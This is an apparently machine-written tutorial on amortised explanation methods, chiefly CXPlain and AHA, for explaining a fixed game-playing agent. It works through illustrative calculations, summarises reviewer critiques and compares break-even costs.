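# Training a separate network once to explain the decisions of a fixed agent

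## Explaining a fixed agent, one input at a time or with a trained network

Amortised explanation is a technique in explainable machine learning in which one neural network, the explainer, learns to explain the decisions of another, the target agent. The target agent's weights stay fixed. The explainer is trained once and then produces an explanation for each new input in a single pass. The older practice computes every explanation from scratch, by searching, sampling or optimising around that input. To amortise a cost is to spread it out. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term to variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions, where researchers had to solve similar problems repeatedly.

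The main advantage of a trained explainer is speed. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient XAI Techniques* that SHAP, a popular per-input method, takes around 27 seconds to explain one image of 32 by 32 pixels. That is far too slow to keep up with an agent that acts many times a second. They add that a trained explainer may be somewhat less accurate, since it learns what explanations generally look like instead of concentrating on one case.

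### A small agent to explain

Our example is a paddle game similar to Pong, in which a ball bounces around the screen, a paddle slides along the bottom edge, and a counter in the corner shows the score. Fifteen times a second, the agent receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and moves the paddle left, right or not at all. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes into probabilities for these moves, for example 0.8 for right, 0.15 for staying put and 0.05 for left. A single frame does not show which way the ball is travelling, so such agents usually take in the last few frames together. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which explains agents that play Atari games, builds the state from several recent frames and defines the policy on that state. Below, $x$ stands for the policy's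 whole input, however many frames it contains.

Why did the agent move right? One kind of answer is an attribution: a score for each part of $x$, giving its contribution to the output. A sensible player would use the ball and ignore the counter, but the agent may have come to depend on the counter anyway, and an attribution is useful only if it can reveal that. Another kind of answer is a mask, a set of weights $m$ between 0 and 1, one for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 hides it. Hiding a pixel means putting something else there, so the masked picture is

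$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $r$ is a replacement picture, such as a blurred copy of the screen or a flat colour.

The choice of $r$ matters because a replacement can add evidence as well as remove it. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a patch painted green, which may suggest grass to an image classifier and so raise the probability of a giraffe. In the paddle game, painting over the ball leaves a screen without a ball, which the agent may have seen between points and learned to respond to differently. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 published methods that simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the results as scores,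 so two of them can explain the same decision differently without either containing a mistake.

### Two optimisation problems

The search for a mask minimises a loss $L(m; x)$, which measures how badly the mask $m$ explains the decision at $x$. Dabkowski and Gal build their loss for image classifiers from four terms. One penalises ragged masks and another penalises large ones. The third is low when the classifier still recognises the object from the part the mask keeps, and the fourth is low when the classifier fails to recognise it from the rest. In the paddle game, the agent moving right takes the place of the classifier recognising the object. A good mask is then a small, smooth region that is enough for the agent to move right, and without which it would probably do something else.

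There are two ways to use this objective.

| | Per input | Amortised |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser looks for | one mask $m$ | explainer weights $\varphi$ |
| The problem | $\min_m L(m; x)$ for this $x$ | $\min_\varphi \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[L(g_\varphi(x); x)]$ |
| Work for the next input | solve again | one pass through $g_\varphi$ |

Here $g_\varphi$ is the explainer, $p$ is the distribution of training inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $p$. Both columns use the same $L$.

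Dabkowski and Gal discuss both optimizing a mask for each image separately and training a network to produce the masks. Optimizing a mask for one image normally takes more than 100 iterations. Their masking network, after training on 250,000 images, processes more than 100 images a second on a standard graphics processor. They trained a separate network for each of three classifiers, so each network is specific to one classifier.

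They also report a failure that the score did not reveal. The network receives an image and the class to explain. When the class given in training was always the correct one, the network learned to ignore it and mask the dominant object every time. They fixed this by supplying a false class in 30 per cent of cases, where only an empty mask scores well. An explainer for the paddle game could fail in the same way, highlighting the ball regardless of what the agent did or why.

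### The amortisation gap

Let $m^*(x)$ be the best mask for $x$. By definition no other mask scores lower there, including the one the explainer produces, so $L(g_\varphi(x); x) \ge L(m^*(x); x)$ for every $x$. Averaging over inputs gives the amortisation gap:

$$\text{Gap}_p(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[L(g_\varphi(x);x) - L(m^*(x);x)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

To see where it comes from, let $\varphi^\circ$ be the best weights that this network could have on the distribution $p$, and $\hat\varphi$ the weights that training actually delivers. Adding and subtracting the score of $\varphi^\circ$ splits the gap:

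$$\text{Gap}_p(\hat\varphi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\big[L(g_{\varphi^\circ}(x);x) - L(m^*(x);x)\big]}_{\text{limited capacity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\big[L(g_{\hat\varphi}(x);x) - L(g_{\varphi^\circ}(x);x)\big]}_{\text{imperfect training}}.$$

The capacity term remains even with perfect training, because one set of weights has to serve all inputs. The training term covers an optimiser that stopped too early or settled on a poor solution, and also a training sample too small to represent $p$. If the explainer is later used on inputs from another distribution $q$, there is a further term, $\text{Gap}_q(\hat\varphi) - \text{Gap}_p(\hat\varphi)$. This term can be positive or negative, but an explainer trained on ordinary rallies would probably do worse on a level with two balls.

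The idea comes from work on variational autoencoders, networks that compress data and generate it again. They use one trained encoder to do inference for every data point instead of solving each separately. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) compared trained encoders with solutions optimised one image at a time. The amortisation gap, the loss from relying on the shared encoder, made up 1.34 of a total shortfall of 2.77 nats (a unit of log-probability) on handwritten digits and 37.47 of 52.22 on simplified colour photographs. A larger encoder cut the gap on pictures of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. These numbers do not carry over to explainers, but it seems reasonable to expect their gap to widen on harder data too.

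Papers use "amortization gap" slightly differently. Cremer and colleagues measure capacity and training error together, whereas *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) uses the term only for capacity and lists the optimisation gap separately. Enlarging the network is only a partial solution. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a network family with too little capacity widens the gap on the training data, while an over-expressive one generalises worse. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) isolates the generalisation problem. In an autoencoder trained on digits, the test score deteriorated only slightly as training went on when the encoder's answers on test images were replaced with individually optimised ones.

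Cremer and colleagues identify a separate shortfall, the approximation gap, which remains even with the best solution for each input. Its counterpart here is whatever a mask cannot express, no matter how much computation is used to find it. If the agent moved right because the ball was to the right of the paddle, the best possible mask shows the ball and the paddle but leaves out the relation between them.

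A smaller amortisation gap does not always mean a better explanation. The gap compares scores under $L$, which is a proxy for faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what drives the agent. Dabkowski and Gal found that masks optimised for a single image overfit it badly. These masks could change the classifier's output through tiny artefacts that reveal nothing about what the classifier normally uses, and the heavy smoothing needed to suppress the artefacts made the masks blurry. It is harder for a trained network to produce such artefacts for every image at once, so the explainer can score worse under $L$ and still give the more useful mask. This is a reason to test explanations with something other than the objective that produced them.

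A poor output can at least be caught one input at a time. Amos recommends checking an amortised solution when the check takes little compute, and sending failures to a slower solver. For a mask, this means running the agent on the kept part and on the remainder, computing $L$, and starting the full search if the score is bad. The check works only while someone can still run the agent on chosen inputs.

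### Training on finished explanations or on the objective

The amortised problem above trains the explainer directly on $L$. An alternative is to compute explanations $m^*(x)$ for a set of inputs by some slow method, then train the explainer to reproduce them:

$$\min_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\big\| g_\varphi(x) - m^*(x) \big\|^2 .$$

Amos calls this regression-based learning, in contrast to objective-based learning. Its practical advantage is that training the explainer doesn't require derivatives of the agent, or running the agent again once the labels exist.

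The drawback is that squared distance does not measure how an error affects the agent's action. Suppose the label is a mask around the ball. One explainer omits ten pixels of ball and another adds ten pixels of wall. The squared errors are equal, yet only the omission might stop the agent from moving right. Ties also cause trouble. If the ball in the current frame and the ball in the previous frame explain the move equally well, and the slow method picks between them more or less at random, regression pulls the explainer towards a half-strength mask over both, which may not explain the move well. Training on $L$ lets the explainer settle on either one, but, as Amos notes, that approach can get stuck in local optima, and it usually needs gradients of the objective. With a mask objective, those gradients must be backpropagated through the target agent.

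Computing the labels also takes a lot of computation. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) uses a fairly simple label to compute, the change in a model's error when one feature is removed, and still needs $N(p+1)$ runs of the model for $N$ training examples with $p$ features each (this $p$ is a count, unrelated to the distribution above). Exact Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which features could be revealed, take too much computation for all but small inputs.

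Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that the labels need not be exact. Let $\tilde{a}(x)$ be a rough estimate of the true explanation $a(x)$, correct on average though noisy in each case. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| g_\varphi(x) - \tilde a(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\| g_\varphi(x) - a(x)\|^2 + \text{noise variance}.$$

The variance does not depend on $\varphi$, so the weights that minimise the left side also minimise the error against the truth. Noise in the estimates therefore slows training but does not change the optimal weights. If the estimates are biased, meaning wrong on average, the explainer learns the wrong function, and more data will not correct it.

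### When the training pays for itself

Let $T$ be the one-time cost of training, including any labels, $c_{\text{input}}$ the cost of one per-input explanation, and $c_{\text{pass}}$ the cost of one pass through the explainer. After $n$ explanations the per-input route has cost $n\,c_{\text{input}}$ and the amortised route $T + n\,c_{\text{pass}}$. They are equal at the break-even point

$$n^* = \frac{T}{c_{\text{input}} - c_{\text{pass}}}.$$

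Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 14,400 seconds (four hours), a per-input search takes 10 seconds, and a pass through the explainer takes 0.01 seconds. Then $n^* = 14{,}400 / 9.99 \approx 1{,}441.4$, so the explainer takes less total time from the 1,442nd explanation on. At fifteen decisions a second, the paddle agent makes 1,442 decisions in about 96 seconds of play.

An investigator who wants to understand ten bad moves does not need to train an explainer, since ten searches take under two minutes. Watching explanations live requires a trained explainer, whatever the break-even point, because a new decision arrives every 0.067 seconds and only the trained explainer can keep up. The formula also assumes that the agent stays the same. If its developer updates it, the explainer still describes the old version, and retraining it probably takes all or part of $T$ again.

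If an explainer trains on $N$ finished explanations, each made with the full per-input computation, then $T \ge N c_{\text{input}}$, so the break-even point $n^*$ is larger than $N$. The explainer has to explain more new inputs than it had labelled ones before it saves any compute. Noisy labels that take less compute to produce are therefore very useful. With them, Covert and colleagues found amortisation more efficient for one task, scoring the value of training data, from somewhere above a thousand data points. Amos warns that learning the amortised model often takes more compute than solving the original problems would have.

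### Three meanings of "causal"

Several explainers carry the word "causal" in their names, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The removal-based sense goes back to the economist Clive Granger, who proposed that one quantity causes another if knowing the first improves predictions of the second. Schwab and Karlen adapt this to models by treating an input feature as a cause if hiding it makes the model's predictions worse. Granger had to assume that the data include every relevant variable and that causes come before their effects, which nobody can verify in economic data. Schwab and Karlen point out that both assumptions hold by construction for a deterministic network, because the input precedes the output and nothing else influences the output. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not settle what should replace the hidden feature.

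In the interventional sense, a variable is a cause if setting it to different values changes what happens downstream, which is a stricter condition than correlation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) has an example that can be adapted to the paddle game. Suppose the screen also has a lamp that always lights on the side where the ball is. The ball is equally often on either side, and the policy uses only the ball, outputting 1 for right and 0 for left. When the ball is on the right, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above its average. How Shapley values divide this 1/2 between the ball and the lamp depends on what "hiding the ball" means. If it means averaging over the ball positions consistent with the lamp, the lamp still reveals which side the ball is on, and each gets 1/4. If it means drawing the ball's position without regard to the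 lamp, the ball gets the whole 1/2 and the lamp gets nothing.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the second procedure is right, since it corresponds to an intervention and the policy never used the lamp. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature's causal relevance as the largest difference that any two settings of it can make to the distribution of the output, which is also zero for the lamp. However, separating the ball and the lamp means running the agent on screens that never occur in play, where it may behave oddly. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two procedures on credit risk and biological discovery and favours neither overall, since a different one did better in each. For somebody who wants to know what a particular agent responds to, Janzing and colleagues' requirement that the lamp be given no importance seems obvious.

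A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as the claim that the agent would have moved left on this screen if the ball had been on the left. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating association, intervention and counterfactual as three rungs of a ladder. They insist that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. For instance, we could know that moving the ball changes the action on 70 per cent of screens without knowing whether it does so on this one. They regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about the paddle agent's immediate output are easier to check because its policy is a fixed function, so anyone who can run it can edit the screen and read off the new probabilities.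 It is much harder to establish whether the agent would have lost the point, because that also depends on the game.

The three senses overlap. Hiding the ball is itself an intervention on the input. In their catalogue of removal methods, Covert and colleagues class it as subtractive counterfactual reasoning, which means reasoning about what would happen without something. But we can know that the ball mattered without knowing what the agent would have done if the ball had been somewhere else.

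All of this concerns what causes the agent's output, which is a separate question from what causes events in the world. Janzing and colleagues separate the two by distinguishing an object's real features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. An agent that had learned to follow the lamp would move right because of the lamp, even though the lamp has no effect on the ball. Conversely, moving right may save the point, but no mask over the screen will show that it does.

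### What an explainer needs from the agent

A method that leaves the agent's weights unchanged may still need considerable access to the agent. The minimum is a log of its past observations and actions. Researchers can train an imitation of the agent on this log and study the imitation, but Schwab and Karlen warn that mimic models are not guaranteed to match the original's behaviour. The log also contains no masked screens, so researchers cannot use it to see how the agent would have responded to one.

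That requires queries, the ability to submit chosen inputs and read the outputs. Schwab and Karlen's method needs queries and the correct answers for its training examples, but no knowledge of the model's internals. Using gradients requires more access, because derivatives have to be passed back through the agent's own weights. Dabkowski and Gal's method trains through the classifier in this way, so it applies only to differentiable classifiers, despite the "black box" in the paper's title. Its masking network works without the classifier only after training. Answering questions about consequences requires rerunning the environment, ideally from a saved moment and with the same random events, which is easy enough for a video game but may be impossible for a robot or a live market.

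Changing the agent is often not an option. If a regulator or safety team has approved a particular set of weights, the approval may not cover a retrained agent. A third-party agent may be available only through an interface, with no access to its weights. If an agent is already in use, people want explanations of decisions it has already made, and a modified version could at best explain its own decisions.

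This rules out a popular approach, building attention into the agent. An attention module is a layer that weights parts of the input before the rest of the network uses them, and those weights also show what the agent relies on. Adding the module to an existing agent without one changes what all the later layers receive, so the module and usually the layers around it must be trained, and the new policy may act differently from the old one. For this reason, Shi and colleagues object that attention-augmented methods cannot interpret an agent whose training is over or whose structure cannot change. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that had attention from the start, provided that somebody can read its internal values. Even then, Shi and colleagues argue, attention picks out what is salient to a decision, which is different from what caused it.

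## CXPlain, a network that predicts how much each input mattered

CXPlain is an early explainer that works on any kind of model. Schwab and Karlen write that its training objective first appeared in an attentive mixture of experts, a specially designed network that learned to make predictions and score its own inputs at the same time. CXPlain moved the scoring into a separate network, so the target model could stay as it was. Shi and colleagues later extended the objective to sequences of Atari frames. *Don't be fooled* (2023), a paper on evaluating explanation methods, cites CXPlain among the sources for amortised explanation by removal.

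### How the training works

Let $f$ be the target model, $x$ an input with $p$ features, $y$ the correct answer and $\ell$ the loss that measures the model's error. For a classifier, $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. CXPlain first runs the model on the whole input. It then hides feature $i$, leaves everything else in place, runs the model again and records how much the error rises:

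$$\Delta_i(x) = \ell\big(y, f(x_{\setminus i})\big) - \ell\big(y, f(x)\big).$$

After doing this for every feature, it divides each rise by the total to get importance weights that sum to 1:

$$\omega_i(x) = \frac{\Delta_i(x)}{\sum_j \Delta_j(x)}.$$

These weights are the labels. The explainer takes $x$ and outputs its own weights $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_p$, which a final softmax layer makes positive and scales to sum to 1. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of weights, averaged over the $N$ training inputs:

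$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_i \omega_i(x)\,\ln\frac{\omega_i(x)}{\hat a_i(x)}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. CXPlain trains on finished explanations, using the KL divergence instead of squared distance.

After training, the explainer uses only a new input $x$ to predict the effect that hiding each feature would have. Explaining $x$ therefore doesn't require hiding any features, running the target model or knowing the correct answer.

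### Three features of the paddle game

Suppose we split the paddle agent's screen into three features: the ball, the paddle and the score counter. CXPlain needs a correct answer and the game doesn't supply one, so we use the action the agent preferred on the full screen, which was to move right. The loss is $-\ln P(\text{right})$. The probabilities below are invented.

| Screen | $P(\text{right})$ | Loss | Rise in loss | Weight |
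|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.80 | 0.223 | | |
| Ball hidden | 0.20 | 1.609 | 1.386 | 0.602 |
| Paddle hidden | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.301 |
| Counter hidden | 0.64 | 0.446 | 0.223 | 0.097 |

Four runs of the agent produce the whole table. Dividing each rise by the total of 2.303 gives the last column. The KL divergence from these weights is 0.206 for an untrained explainer that gives every feature a weight of one third, and 0.006 for an explainer that outputs 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12.

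Dividing by the total discards the overall size of the effects. If every rise were a tenth as large, so that hiding the ball lowered the probability only from 0.80 to about 0.70, the weights would be the same. An agent that barely reacts to any input can therefore get the same explanation as one that reacts strongly.

The formula can also produce negative weights, which a softmax layer cannot output. For example, if the counter distracts the agent, hiding it makes the agent more confident, so the loss falls and the counter gets a negative weight. An implementation could set negative weights to zero, but then a distracting feature would look the same as an irrelevant one.

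### Uncertainty from an ensemble

A single explainer's output doesn't show when its scores are little better than guesses. Schwab and Karlen address this with the bootstrap, a statistical technique that resamples a dataset to measure how much a result depends on the particular examples in it. They draw $N$ examples at random with replacement from the $N$ training examples, so some appear several times and others not at all, and train an explainer on that draw. They do this $M$ times. A feature's score is the median of its scores from the $M$ explainers. In their experiments, its uncertainty is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those scores.

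Suppose five explainers give the ball scores of 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.70, and the counter scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.24 and 0.31. The ensemble's score for the ball is 0.60, with an interval about 0.13 wide. Its score for the counter is 0.10, with an interval about 0.27 wide, which is too wide to tell whether the agent uses the counter at all. That would be a good reason to hide the counter and check whether the agent's decisions change.

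Schwab and Karlen tested the intervals on 100 unseen handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels by how much hiding each one changed the classifier's output and also by the explainer's scores, then took the difference between a pixel's two ranks as the explainer's error. With just five explainers, the width of the intervals tracked these errors significantly better than random numbers did, and with 100 it tracked them better still. The test covered only the 2.5 per cent of pixels with the largest real effect, so it doesn't show whether the interval would be wide for a pixel that the explainer highlighted but the classifier ignored.

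The intervals also miss any mistake that all the explainers share. Every explainer in the ensemble learns from labels made in the same way, so if the labels are misleading, the explainers will probably give similar wrong answers. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead uses the target model's uncertainty to separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

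### Digits, animals and short messages

Schwab and Karlen ran three experiments, two on images and one on text.

| | Handwritten digits | Photographs | Short messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of the target model | 8 or 3 | gorilla or zebra | positive or negative |
| Type of target model | neural network | neural network | random forest |
| Its accuracy | 99.85% | 96.73% | 76.32% |
| Time to train the explainer | 289 or 499 seconds | 372 seconds | 126 seconds |
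| Outcome | level with the best rival | better than the best rival | judged by eye |

The digits come from the MNIST dataset and the photographs from ImageNet. Schwab and Karlen divided each image into a 14 by 14 grid and treated each of the 196 blocks as one feature, so labelling one training image takes 197 runs of the classifier. On the digits they tried two explainers, a plain multilayer perceptron and a U-net, a network designed to mark out regions of an image.

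The comparison methods included LIME, which fits a simple model to the target's behaviour around one input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Both run the target on altered copies of the input, 10,000 per image in these experiments. The others included DeepSHAP, a faster variant of SHAP, and two gradient-based methods. All three need access to the target network's internals.

To compare the methods, Schwab and Karlen took 100 test images for each task, hid the pixels that each method ranked highest (the top 10 per cent for digits and 30 per cent for photographs), and measured how far the classifier's log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.50 counts as 4.6. On digits, the U-net was competitive with DeepSHAP, the strongest rival, and significantly better than the multilayer perceptron. On photographs, it significantly outperformed LIME, the strongest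 rival. This is a good result for a method that doesn't use the classifier's internals, though it comes from small samples on two binary tasks.

CXPlain also produced explanations significantly faster than LIME and SHAP, by orders of magnitude according to the paper, and about as fast as the gradient methods. The training times in the table exclude labelling and cover only the chosen explainer, which Schwab and Karlen selected from five tuning runs, so the full one-time setup took longer. Labelling takes fairly little compute compared with SHAP, since 1,000 training images need 197,000 runs of the classifier, about as many as 20 SHAP explanations at the paper's setting.

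Schwab and Karlen also favour CXPlain because its maps looked more focused, but this is weak evidence that it explains the classifier better. On one photograph, SHAP and LIME gave weight to the wall behind a gorilla, whereas CXPlain put nearly all of it on the gorilla. Gorillas and zebras tend to appear against different backgrounds, so the classifier may well have used the wall, in which case a faithful explanation should show it. A trained explainer can also learn to highlight the main object by default, as Dabkowski and Gal's network did.

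The evidence from the messages is even weaker. The explainer gave high scores to words with positive or negative connotations. A sensible classifier would use those words, but this one was wrong about almost a quarter of the messages, so it may not have relied on them. The experiment does show that the method runs on a random forest, which has no gradients to pass back.

### Who needs a fast explanation of a rare failure?

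NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews along with the authors' response. Reviewer 1, who reported little familiarity with the field, doubted that a trained explainer was a reasonable goal. The reviewer argued that people would mostly use explanations to investigate outliers and failures. These are rare, so speed matters little, and it is hard to guarantee that an explainer will be right about them unless its designers planned for them.

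The accuracy figures support this. The digit classifier makes about three mistakes in 2,000 images, so its explainer's training data must have included very few mistakes, and the classifier probably made none on the 100 test digits.

In their response to the NeurIPS reviewers, Schwab and Karlen concede that computing the weights $\omega$ directly is preferable when the correct answer is known, for example when debugging a model during development, because the direct computation involves no uncertainty. The trained explainer is for cases where the correct answer is unknown. According to their code's documentation, it needs correct answers for training but can then explain predictions without them.

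I think the objection still holds for failures. People investigating a failure usually already know the right answer, since that is how they recognised the failure, so they can compute $\omega$ directly.

Even when nobody knows the right answer, we can avoid both SHAP and a trained explainer by using the model's own output as the answer, as in the paddle example, and hiding the features one at a time. For the images above, this takes 197 runs, about a fiftieth of what SHAP and LIME used. The published comparison does not include this method. A trained explainer would still be faster, and it works when nobody can run the target model any more, but it has a much smaller advantage over this simpler method than over SHAP.

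Reviewer 1 also noticed that the score doesn't capture changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose the correct move is to go right, and the agent gives right a probability of 0.1, left 0.8 and staying put 0.1. Hiding the counter lowers left to 0.1 and raises staying put to 0.8. The agent's action changes, but the probability of going right is still 0.1, so the loss doesn't change and the counter scores zero. Using the agent's original action, left, as the label solves this problem, because hiding the counter then raises the loss by $\ln(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.08$. That label seems better for explaining an agent anyway.

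### Features that stand in for each other

Reviewer 3 objected to hiding features one by one, calling it essentially equivalent to assuming that their contributions add up. That assumption is very unlikely to hold for a deep network.

The problem is clearest when two features carry the same information. Suppose the screen again has a lamp that lights on the side where the ball is, and this agent moves right if either the ball or the lamp indicates right. Hiding either one leaves the probability of moving right at 0.80, because the other is enough, so the loss doesn't rise in either case. If hiding the score counter still raises the loss by 0.223, the counter's weight after normalisation is 1. CXPlain's label for this screen would therefore put all the importance on the counter, and a perfectly trained explainer would reproduce that label.

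Shapley values avoid this because they also account for what happens when several features are hidden together. If hiding both the ball and the lamp raises the loss by 1.386, and hiding the counter independently adds 0.223, the ball and the lamp each get 0.43 of the total and the counter gets 0.14. Shapley values require more runs of the agent, though. Three features take eight runs instead of four, and the image experiments would take $2^{196}$, so in practice researchers have to estimate the values. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains an explainer to output Shapley values without precomputed labels, because producing a large set of them would take too much computation.

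The reviewer's objection holds, but its wording is a little too strong, since hiding single features does register some interactions. If the agent needs both the ball and the paddle to choose its move, hiding either one raises the loss, and both get credit. But the weights cannot show that the two work together. Schwab and Karlen group neighbouring pixels into blocks because removing one pixel rarely changes anything. This deals with duplication between neighbours, but not between distant objects such as a ball and a lamp on opposite sides of the screen. The paper does not list interactions among its limitations.

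### What goes in the hidden feature's place

Reviewer 3 also asked why a zero or an average value should be a meaningful replacement, and recommended two papers that use a distribution of values instead. Schwab and Karlen cite both papers in the published version and accept that such schemes could be more principled. They still consider the average a valid choice for most data, and zero a valid choice if it has no special meaning.

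In the digit images, zero is the black background. An 8 has strokes on its left side that a 3 lacks. In a picture of a 3 those places are already black, so filling them with zeros changes nothing and the rise in error is exactly zero. The labels therefore mark the empty left side as irrelevant, although its emptiness is a large part of what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Filling the blocks from other digits would sometimes put a stroke there and show that the classifier's output depends on that area.

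The authors thus accept the objection in principle, but a better replacement again requires choosing between two ways of drawing values. Janzing and colleagues recommend sampling the hidden feature without regard to the rest of the input. *PredDiff* (2021) instead uses conditional expectations, which take the remaining features into account, and also measures interactions between features.

### A test that resembles the training

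Reviewer 3's last complaint was that the performance measure may be closer to CXPlain's training objective than to those of competing methods, which would bias the comparison.

A little algebra supports the suspicion. Let $p_0$ be the probability of the correct class on the full image and $p_1$ the probability with one block hidden. CXPlain's label is built on the rise in loss, $\ln(p_0/p_1)$. The test measures the fall in log odds, which is

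$$\ln\frac{p_0}{p_1} + \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

The first term is the training quantity. Since $p_0$ is fixed for a given image, both expressions grow as $p_1$ falls, so they rank single blocks in the same order if training and test use the same replacement value.

The test is not circular, however, because it hides about 20 blocks together for the digits and about 59 for the photographs, while the labels come from hiding one block at a time. CXPlain's good scores therefore suggest that ignoring interactions between blocks did little harm to the explanations on these images. Schwab and Karlen also took the test's design from earlier work by Shrikumar and colleagues. I think the results show that CXPlain is good at finding pixels whose removal hurts the classifier. The test does not measure how well either method estimates Shapley values, which is SHAP's actual purpose.

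These tests also use images with a third of their pixels missing, which are unlike anything the classifier trained on. *F-Fidelity* (2024) calls this a significant limitation of evaluation by removal. One remedy, called ROAR, retrains a model for every explanation method being compared. This takes a lot of computation, and the explanations are then tested on a different model from the one they were meant to explain.

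### "Causal" without changing a value

Reviewer 3 was disappointed to find, deep in the methods section, that the paper uses Granger's definition of causality rather than Pearl's causal models, and urged the authors to say so as early as possible. Reviewer 2 worried that most readers would expect to learn what happens under an intervention. The authors replied that they were not trying to estimate the effect of changing a feature's value.

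According to the meta-review of Schwab and Karlen's paper, the reviewers found the response compelling. But Reviewer 2 raised the score only from 4 to 5 and still wanted a careful definition of "causal". The published paper lists as a limitation that its associations are causal only in the sense that a feature improved the model's predictions. However, it still doesn't mention Granger until the methods section, and the abstract uses the phrase "causal learning task" without qualification. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the score more exactly, as the influence of adding a feature to the set of inputs.

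In the paddle example, we therefore cannot tell from the counter's weight of 0.097 whether the agent would move left if the counter showed 9–0 instead of 0–0.

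## When one-time training pays, in measured cost and accuracy

Schwab and Karlen's training times for CXPlain exclude the labelling, so they don't give a break-even point. Papers on four later systems report training time and explanation accuracy more fully. All four systems explain classifiers rather than agents. A classifier labels one image, text or heartbeat at a time, and its label doesn't affect the next input. The timings should apply reasonably well to agents of similar size, but the accuracy figures may not, because an agent's actions can lead it to inputs unlike any in the explainer's training data.

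### Training on the order of importance

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer called AHA on two standard tests of an attribution. The deletion test blanks out an image's pixels from most to least important and averages the probability of the predicted class along the way. A low score is better because a good ranking makes the probability drop early. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a high score is better. AHA's main loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score.

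In the paddle game, the deletion score uses the probability of moving right instead of the class probability. That probability was 0.20 with the ball hidden and 0.64 with the counter hidden. Suppose it is 0.15 with the ball and paddle hidden, 0.18 with the ball and counter hidden, and 0.10 with all three hidden. An explanation that ranks the ball first, the paddle second and the counter last has a deletion score of (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10)/3 = 0.15. One that ranks the counter first, the ball second and the paddle last scores (0.64 + 0.18 + 0.10)/3 ≈ 0.31, which is much worse.

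These tests use only the order of the scores, which is awkward for training. Raising the ball's score from 0.7 to 0.8 changes nothing unless the ball overtakes another feature, and then the result jumps. There is no slope for gradient descent to follow. Schinagl and colleagues therefore replace sorting with a smooth approximation. With $N$ features there are $N$ target positions $p_j$, spaced evenly from 1 down to $1/N$. The match between a feature with score $a_i$ and position $j$ is

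$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_i-p_j)^2}{\tau}\right),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how blurred the sorting is. During training, random noise added to the squared distances lets the explainer try out different orders. The algorithm then rescales the rows and columns of this table of matches until each sums to 1, which gives the share of every rank that each feature holds.

If the ball and the paddle are the only objects, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, positions 1 and 0.5, $\tau = 0.05$ and no noise, the ball gets 95 per cent of first place and the paddle 5 per cent. The first step of the soft deletion test then hides 95 per cent of the ball and 5 per cent of the paddle. With scores of 0.76 and 0.74, the split would be 55 to 45. Half-hiding both objects probably lowers the agent's confidence less than hiding the ball completely, so the loss is lower when the scores are clearly apart.

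Training the explainer requires the classifier's weights, because gradients run from the classifier's output back through the softly masked picture and into the explainer. A single pass through the finished explainer does not require them. Ranking every pixel separately would risk producing the kind of artefact that Dabkowski and Gal found. AHA instead ranks the cells of a grid, 7 to 28 cells to a side, and changes the grid's size and position during training. It samples 16 points along each curve rather than blanking out one cell at a time.

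### Break-even points for the image explainer

The main network being explained is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Training the explainer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, and each explanation then took 0.016 seconds.

An optional refinement step briefly fine-tunes the trained explainer on the input image, using the training loss, before producing the map. This brings back some per-input computation. With three gradient steps, the time rises to 0.547 seconds, and the classifier's weights are needed again.

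Schinagl and colleagues compare the compute their method needs with that of three slower methods. MDA searches for the best ordering of patches separately for each image, TIS runs the classifier on many subsets of the patches, and ViT-CX scores the effect of masking groups of patches. The short training run samples 8 points along each curve instead of 16 and takes about two hours.

| Per-input method | Seconds per image | Break-even, full training | The same, with refinement | Break-even, short training | The same, with refinement |
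|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 1,190 | 1,240 | 530 | 550 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 14,070 | 26,130 | 6,250 | 11,610 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 19,190 | 51,760 | 8,530 | 23,000 |

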